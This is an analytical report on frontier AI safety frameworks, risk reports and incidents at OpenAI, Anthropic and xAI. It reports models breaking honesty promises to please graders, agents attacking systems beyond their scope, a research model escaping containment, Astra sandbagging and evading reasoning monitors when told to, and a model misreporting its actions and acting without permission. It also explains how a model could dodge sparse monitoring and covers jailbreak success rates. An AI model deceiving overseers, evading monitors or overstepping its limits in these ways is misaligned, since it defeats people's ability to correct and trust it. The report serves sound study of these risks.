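A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, rather than what its developers want. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things, so ordinary tests can't easily tell them apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise they had made to be honest.

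The experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

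The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A version that others had trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as responsive as the ordinary version to the grader's supposed preferences.

These results don't show how often a released model would lie, because the o3 versions had received no safety training and the increase was stronger on some tests than on others. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model treats reward as its final aim or pleases its grader to protect some other aim. The second kind of model would be much more dangerous, because it would have no reason to keep behaving well once people could no longer correct it. Still, the experiment shows how a model could come to behave well only when it expects a reward, and OpenAI found something similar when it investigated the training behind the Hugging Face attack.

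Laboratory tests have also produced some evidence of behaviour closer to the third invented case. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models to work as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. They report cases in which a model covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts in a way that would shape later outcomes. Because the scenarios were constructed, they show that models can behave like this but not how often they do so in normal work.

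### Better results from newer models

The main evidence against a steadily growing danger is that Astra, released two months after the Hugging Face attack, seems to behave better than the model before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misalignment. In realistic office and browsing tests, it was also significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised purchases.

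Astra is also far better at hacking than Sol, yet its rate of serious misbehaviour is half of Sol's. This is good evidence that developers can reduce misbehaviour when they work on it. But if Astra does twice as many tasks as Sol did, the number of serious cases stays the same, and a more capable model could do more harm in each one.

Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon are also mostly reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. This is a milder form of what happened at OpenAI, where agents worked hard to fool an automatic scorer but, as far as OpenAI could tell, made very little effort to deceive human reviewers.

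Better scores could also mean that models have learned what the tests reward. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. The experiment with o3 shows why this worry is reasonable. Monitoring models' written reasoning, one of the main ways to check, is becoming less reliable.

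### Did the tests cause the behaviour?

Sceptics can argue that these incidents mostly reflect bad test design. OpenAI told its agents to attack software, removed their usual safeguards and let some of them run for much longer than customers can run them. It also gave them tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

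In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic similarly told Congress that the configuration error explained its own incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this claim, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

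The argument is strongest for Anthropic's four cases, because a model told to attack simulated targets, with no reason to think they are real, hasn't clearly defied anyone by attacking them. It is weaker for the AISI test, where the internet access was deliberate. It is weakest for the Hugging Face attack, because agents recognised that their actions were out of scope and took them anyway.

Test conditions also can't fully explain a habit of getting around obstacles that existed before the test. OpenAI's training had already rewarded agents for this, and the May incidents happened during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. In one of them, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed. Missing files and broken tools are common in ordinary office work, so a model with this habit will encounter similar obstacles outside a laboratory.

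Loss of control doesn't require a model to have a lasting goal of escaping or taking power, and the sceptics are right that the incidents don't show one. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether the agents' goal was power or a passing score. The goal mainly affects what happens next, because an agent whose only goal is a passing score has no reason to continue once the test is over.

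Better set-ups should make incidents much rarer, but they are not a complete solution, because OpenAI's agents also got past several protections the company had expected to work.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic has made the most detailed public case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of this kind, although it has become less confident over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, "but higher than for previous models". In August 2026, it rated the risk "low" in a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model called Model 2.

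The August report first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on without leaving signs. The evidence is that they are poor at complex reasoning they don't write down, and at disguising their actions. The report then divides misalignment into what Anthropic already knows about and two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

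The risk from each kind of misalignment is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to do and by the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before protections | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
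| Unknown and context-dependent | Less certain | Low, allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

The argument's last two claims are that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough and that nobody is likely to have made the models misaligned on purpose. Given these claims, the risk from the eight pathways would be very low, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

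The claim that Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe rests partly on the expectation that a model would probably need many attempts to succeed, while Anthropic would have to notice only one. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches 10% of harmful actions and a plan needs 50 of them. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If a single action is enough, the chance is only 10%. The calculation assumes that each action is equally likely to be caught. A model that acted only where it expected nobody to look could carry out all 50 with little risk of being caught.

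The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities. If models can hide serious misbehaviour, finding little of it is much weaker evidence that it is rare. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it thinks and that dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

Mowshowitz accepts the rating of "low" but not all of the reasoning behind it. One objection is that Anthropic may not notice as much as it assumes. Its models ran about 141,000 times with internet access they weren't supposed to have, and broke into real systems in the process. The models hadn't hidden anything, yet the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Its first search also missed the fourth case, which strengthens this objection.

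Mowshowitz also thinks that the eight pathways describe rather cartoonish villainy, while most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of something else. This criticism is fair, because the agents there interfered with the systems that OpenAI used to train and test its models even though they weren't trying to corrupt safety research or help a future model.

The report was also out of date in one important respect. It covered events up to July 15, and in September Anthropic was still planning its assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test.

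### METR's review

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

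The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and METR agree on the rating, but METR's reason will stop applying sooner. It depends on limits to what models can do, which disappear as models improve, whereas Anthropic's alignment training might keep working on a stronger model. Based on the trend METR has measured, the length of software tasks AI can complete nearly doubled between the last events covered in Anthropic's report and the publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

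A lasting loss of control still looks unlikely with the models that the two organisations assessed. None of the known incidents caused lasting, large-scale harm, and the agents involved were mostly trying to get a result on a test. But the best available reason for confidence is that those models weren't capable enough to escape control for long, and each new model needs to be assessed to see whether that is still true.

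## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

The case for holding back a model depends on its developer being able to detect a dangerous capability before release. For most of the risks in the frameworks, no test measures that capability directly, so developers measure something related to it and then have to argue about how closely the two are related.

### From a threshold to a score to a decision

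Testers judge whether a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology by giving it a task that resembles part of a novice attacker's work, such as explaining why a virology experiment failed. The task leaves out obtaining materials, manual skill, and the months over which a real attacker could keep asking the model questions.

Testers then reduce the answers to a percentage. A score of 60% doesn't show whether the other 40% were trivial slips or included the one step a weapon would depend on. Next, the company compares the score with a partly arbitrary cut-off, such as the ratio of 2.8 in Anthropic's planning trial.

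Finally, people make a judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on one report about the model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. At this step, people can consider some of what the score left out, such as an expert's remark that the model got its quantities wrong. But outsiders mostly see the verdict, and they can't tell how much the evidence or the launch date influenced it.

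Dangerous abilities are easiest to test in cybersecurity, because testers can set the dangerous task itself. Astra, for example, showed directly that it could take control of a computer through a hardened browser. Biology is much harder to test, since the real task is too dangerous to run. Loss of control is probably the hardest, because the risk depends partly on how a model would behave when nobody is watching.

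### xAI's numerical limits

A developer can reduce the room for judgement by committing to a number in advance. Under the framework that xAI (2025) updated in December, a model was acceptable for deployment only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results can check whether a model met these limits, but not whether it crossed OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds for weapons.

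MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting and compare the answers. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist and no in the neutral setting, it has lied.

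*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies on MASK is doing what its instructions seem to call for. People worry about a model that has its own aims and behaves well in tests so that its developers will trust it, and such a model could get a perfect score on MASK. The limit is also laxer than it sounds, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. According to the post, Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied 63% of the time but answered honestly only 14% of the time.

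The limit of 1 in 20 has a different problem because it measures a safeguard, not a capability, and only on a fixed list of questions. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. A user would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer after 14 tries, and a 90% chance after 45. Real refusals aren't independent, however. A good filter might block all 45 wordings, while a user who found one reliable way past a bad filter could use it every time. Both filters could have the same average on a fixed list.

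xAI exceeded its MASK limit within days of first publishing it in August 2025, when it released a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks and that xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Both points bear on the risk, but the framework made no exception for either. Settings matter too. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a summary for customers, gives another xAI model a rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so the same model falls on both sides of the limit.

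Later scores look much better, partly because the test changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports 1.9% on a version that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The zoo question shows why xAI made that correction, but the two figures are not comparable.

By then, the June 2026 framework from xAI (2026) had replaced both numerical limits with "risk tiers", for which it gives no figures, and an overall judgement of the evidence. The Grok 4.6 card nevertheless states that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three times the virologists' average. An early draft by xAI (2025) had suggested an example threshold of 15% on the same test, though it was unclear whether that meant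 a score with safeguards on.

xAI's numbers were badly chosen, but they did make a breach easy to see. Nobody outside the company could now spot a similar one.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

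An example with invented numbers shows how the same test can lose its value. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a new model could really help a novice make a weapon, and that a model with this ability would pass a quick test 99% of the time. When few models knew much biology, perhaps 10% of those without the ability would have passed anyway.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails |
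|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 32% | 4% |

In the second row, a pass raises the estimate only from 30% to 32%. A failure would still be reassuring, but frontier models now rarely fail.

Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, Grok 4 scored 87%, Grok 4.20 91%, Grok 4.5 90.9% and Grok 4.6 90.0%. Grok 4.6 is almost certainly no worse at biology than Grok 4.5, despite its lower score. Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions, and a test like this can't distinguish a model that gives good advice from one that gives much better advice.

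Developers can write harder questions, though few people are qualified to write and check ones that most virologists get wrong. They can also run experiments with people, but the large laboratory trial of novices was out of date by the time its results appeared. The ambiguity extends beyond biology. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

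### When a company cannot rule out a crossing

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's existing rule required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold *or* if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for the second reason. OpenAI reasoned similarly that year when it treated two of its products as High. Its *ChatGPT agent* and *GPT-5* system cards both acknowledge that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

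Under this "cannot rule out" rule, a developer applies safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. This makes sense when the burden of the safeguards is fairly light, because an unnecessary filter does much less harm than a missed danger. Still, Anthropic's classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and protecting the model weights took more than 100 security controls. Anthropic later judged these burdens reasonable.

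The rule also produces weak evidence for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use its findings to persuade governments and other companies to act. But a company's statement that it could not show its model was safe is much less persuasive than evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. Once the safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to pay for the slow experiment that might determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

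Uncertainty is a bigger problem at higher thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which requires a halt in development. If OpenAI halted whenever it doubted that a model was below this level, it might stop for months because of an ability the model didn't have. Waiting for stronger evidence would mean continuing development despite the uncertainty the rule is meant to cover. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in June 2026, when it judged, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons.

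### How much a small test can miss

Larger experiments would reduce the doubt, but they would have to be very large. Suppose 6% of people can complete a laboratory project without AI, and researchers give 75 people an AI model and another 75 only the internet. These figures are close to those of the largest trial so far. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, such a trial would reliably detect AI's effect only if the model raised the success rate to at least about 22%.

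| True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial detects the rise | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (a tenth higher) | Under 5% | About 26,000 |
| 9% (half as high again) | About 10% | About 1,200 |
| 12% (double) | About 25% | About 360 |
| 18% (triple) | About 60% | About 115 |
| 22% | About 80% | About 75 |

If AI doubled the number of people who succeed, the trial would miss the effect about three times in four. On average, four or five people would succeed without AI and nine with it, a gap that can easily arise by chance. In the invented example about mass-casualty attacks, safeguards became worthwhile when AI raised an attacker's chance of success by about a tenth, which is too small an effect for any affordable trial to detect.

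Researchers can detect an effect more easily with the same participants by counting partial progress, as the laboratory trial did when it divided the work into 22 steps. But this brings back the earlier problem, because they must then estimate how much finishing more steps adds to the chance of finishing them all.

Tests of a model's behaviour have a similar limit. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a harmful act. By the same calculation as for Astra's 54,000 simulated tasks, its true rate of harmful acts could still be about 1%, or 10,000 in a million runs. If the true rate were 0.1%, the model would pass the test 74% of the time and then commit about 1,000 harmful acts in a million runs.

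A few hundred test runs can catch a common fault but not a rare one. How much that matters depends on the harm the fault could cause. An act that wastes an hour of someone's time can happen 1,000 times without a disaster, but a single act that helps a model escape its developer's control might lead to one.

### Effort and test recognition

A low score may mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model.

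Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. A tester who allows one try will probably record a failure, even though a user who tries 20 times and can recognise a correct answer will probably get one. Users also have months to find better methods, while a company may have only weeks to test a model before release. A low score is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers made a serious effort and left a wide margin below the threshold.

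Models can also recognise a test and, as xAI acknowledged in its December 2025 framework, may then change their behaviour, intentionally or not. In 9% of xAI's automated audits of Grok 4.20, the model's output stated that it was being tested. xAI noted that this "does not rule out unverbalized awareness", meaning that the model could recognise a test without saying so.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it normally would, or hold back if the test measures its abilities. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognised 270 of its 300 test runs and always behaved well in those. Only the other 30 would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit on its rate of harmful acts would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Thousands more runs that it recognised wouldn't lower that limit. Testers need more realistic settings, or records of real use, which avoid the problem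 but don't exist for a new model until people have started using it.

### What the frameworks leave undefined

Even a perfect test can't show whether a model is too dangerous to release unless the company has decided how much danger it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that no company had done this properly.

The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of which came from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and published the passages and reasoning behind each score. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

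All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Some described the harm they wanted to prevent, and OpenAI and xAI put figures on it, but none stated how likely a harm of that size would have to be before they refused to accept the risk. Eight scored 10% or less on giving numerical thresholds for capability, because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Cut-offs such as 2.8 are hard to defend because a company can't derive a test score from an acceptable level of risk it has never specified.

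The total scores deserve less weight than the finding that the frameworks give no probabilities, which is easier to verify because anyone can read the frameworks. The researchers assessed the companies' written commitments, not their conduct, against a deliberately demanding standard. SaferAI had also helped write the framework from the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the study scored. At least one judgement also looks wrong. The study reports that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 seems to be one.

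### Thresholds as deadlines

Defenders of thresholds can reply that even a rough threshold forces a company to prepare. Anthropic makes this argument about its own policy. It says the policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed its staff to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous biology and chemistry content.

Some of the preparation was useful whether or not any model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, giving the company a chance to notice. To set the limits, its staff had to learn how data normally left its systems, and that knowledge helped them detect other problems.

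This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. Customers and regulators might have demanded some of the same protections. Still, the account is plausible. Karnofsky argues that security teams need time to hire people, and a threshold can give them a deadline even if it doesn't reliably show when a model becomes dangerous.

The reply supports only a weaker version of the premise. Outside cybersecurity, developers mostly can't show that a model has crossed a threshold, but they can tell when they can no longer show that it hasn't. That is enough to justify filters, monitoring and better security, but it is a much weaker basis for stopping development for a year or asking competitors to stop.

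It also matters whether the deadline is binding. Since February 2026, Anthropic has set out many of its safety plans as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress on them. It hopes these goals will motivate its staff as the old requirements did. xAI's experience is a reason for doubt, because the company missed a published target while its critics were watching and released the model anyway.

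## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly delayed models, limited access to them or added safeguards because they were worried about severe harm. Capability thresholds explain only some of these decisions. Others followed an incident or poor results in tests of a model's behaviour, and one followed no particular event.

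### The first cases, in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology that July, when it released ChatGPT agent. Neither company could rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, though neither had confirmed it. In June, OpenAI had seen its models approaching the High level and had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts.

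Neither company announced a delay or limited its model to selected customers. The new restrictions applied to certain biology and chemistry questions from any user. They also had no obvious end date, because a company that can't show its model is dangerous usually can't show that it is safe either.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

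The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so staff who checked the usual records would have found nothing. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to draw harmful answers out of a model.

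After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

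This is fairly reassuring, but the review was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker was most likely to appear. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. An attacker's transcript would also look the same as a red-teamer's, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information.

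Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it is probably right. The lapse does more damage to the credibility of the company's assurances. Its February 2026 Risk Report came out during the lapse and didn't consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks other lapses of this kind are more likely. Outsiders had no way to discover the problem, so for eleven months they had to rely on the company's claim that the safeguards were on.

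### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave early access to organisations that defend computer systems, as gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026) reported. Anthropic held the model back because it was skilled at hacking, and early access gave defenders a head start.

Anthropic made its best-known restriction at its own discretion. No cyber threshold in its policy required it, because the company had removed all references to cyber operations from the policy two months earlier. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, since it had described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

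Despite the limited release, a few contractors at data-labelling firms gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and ended their access within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights or any customer data.

Most people had to wait until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic was now restricting what people could use the model for instead of who could use it. Its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). More than 95% of sessions triggered no filters, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed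 essentially as well as Mythos 5, according to early data from Anthropic quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Anthropic told users when its cyber and biology filters were triggered, but it kept a third safeguard secret, which limited how useful Fable 5 was for AI research. It was concerned about speeding up AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it withdrew the policy. The complaint was fair, because a researcher who doesn't know that a model has been limited may draw the wrong conclusion from a failed experiment or underestimate what the model can do.

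### Astra, from warning to release

Astra is the only model for which a company first said publicly that it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and later said that it had. The table shows OpenAI's decisions about Astra alongside the pauses in training around the same time.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Warned that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
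| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to selected testers |
| September 20 | Paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access |
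| September 28 | Announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Ended the second pause |

OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the first warning and two days after finding that the model had reached its highest threshold, Critical. This timing is consistent with the framework, although it looks odd. OpenAI had started preparing for a Critical model while it was still unsure, so it had done most of the work by the time it made the finding.

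When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it gave the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Ordinary users got a version with stricter refusals, and the model refuses a still broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview in a similar way, but OpenAI released the general and restricted versions at about the same time.

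### The safeguards against misuse

To keep people from using Astra to help with attacks, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers that can block its answers, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards.

It published results for the first layer, the model's own refusals, on a set of cyber jailbreak tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer something it has been trained to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past this layer fell almost fivefold.

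How much this would slow an attacker depends on how jailbreaks work in practice. Suppose an attack needs 20 forbidden answers, and each request independently gets through at the rate OpenAI measured. The attacker would need about 235 requests with Astra and about 49 with Sol, which gives OpenAI nearly 200 more chances to notice the account. If instead one successful wording unlocks the rest of the conversation, the attacker would need about 12 tries to find it and 19 more requests for the other answers, or about 31 in total. The total with Sol would be about 21, so most of the improvement disappears.

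OpenAI says that Astra also resists jailbreaks better over longer exchanges, which matters most in the second case, but gives no figure for this in its safety overview. The overall rate also doesn't distinguish between an 8.5% made up of minor tips, which would be an excellent result, and one that includes working exploits for unknown flaws, which would be alarming.

OpenAI ran the test on its own collection of jailbreaks, and real attackers will look for ones it hasn't seen. But a classifier may still block a request that gets past the model, so the share of real attacks that succeed could be far below 8.5%. A classifier that stopped nine in ten of those requests would reduce the share to less than 1%, provided the same jailbreak didn't get past both the model and the classifier.

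OpenAI's framework requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't set a percentage that counts as sufficient, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% was enough.

Stronger safeguards also burden people with legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the limits would stop some businesses and agencies from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses.

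### The safeguards against Astra itself

The other danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to respect restrictions and added monitoring whenever people outside the company use it with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues.

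To test whether the training had worked, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never tried to reach them, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly.

OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about and had been working to prevent. The fall from 56% to zero is impressive and is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of.

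OpenAI was also coming to depend more on monitoring models' written reasoning, even as this safeguard was getting weaker. Monitors check the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

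OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to do this, and that without such instructions Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol did. It also found no sign of reasoning concealed in apparently unrelated text. The release therefore relied more on the model behaving well, while OpenAI had a less reliable way to check that it did. OpenAI was right to disclose this at launch, but the disclosure makes "sufficiently minimize" harder to accept on trust.

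### From release back to training

The threshold for Astra was originally a reason to be careful about deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened in a laboratory, where release safeguards were off. OpenAI responded mainly by holding back training itself.

The two-week pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety. It attributed the pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it later described the pause as coming after the incident. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

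During the pause, OpenAI moved its riskier training into more isolated computing environments and extended its monitoring, which had missed some of the runs in which models used tools. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, whereas in July it found out about the break-in six days after it ended. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, an expense that will continue long after the pause.

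These measures didn't prevent a second failure. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and gained limited internet access. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the "kill switch" also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

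During that pause, OpenAI proposed a more permanent check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but the company admits it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

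A check on training and internal use is especially important for models that the public never sees. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, the stronger of the two models in that month's Risk Report, and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Yet Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming and generating data. Keeping Model 2 from customers protected the public against misuse but did little to reduce the risk that it would sabotage work inside the company.

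### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's firmest decision, announced on September 28, was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October and was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

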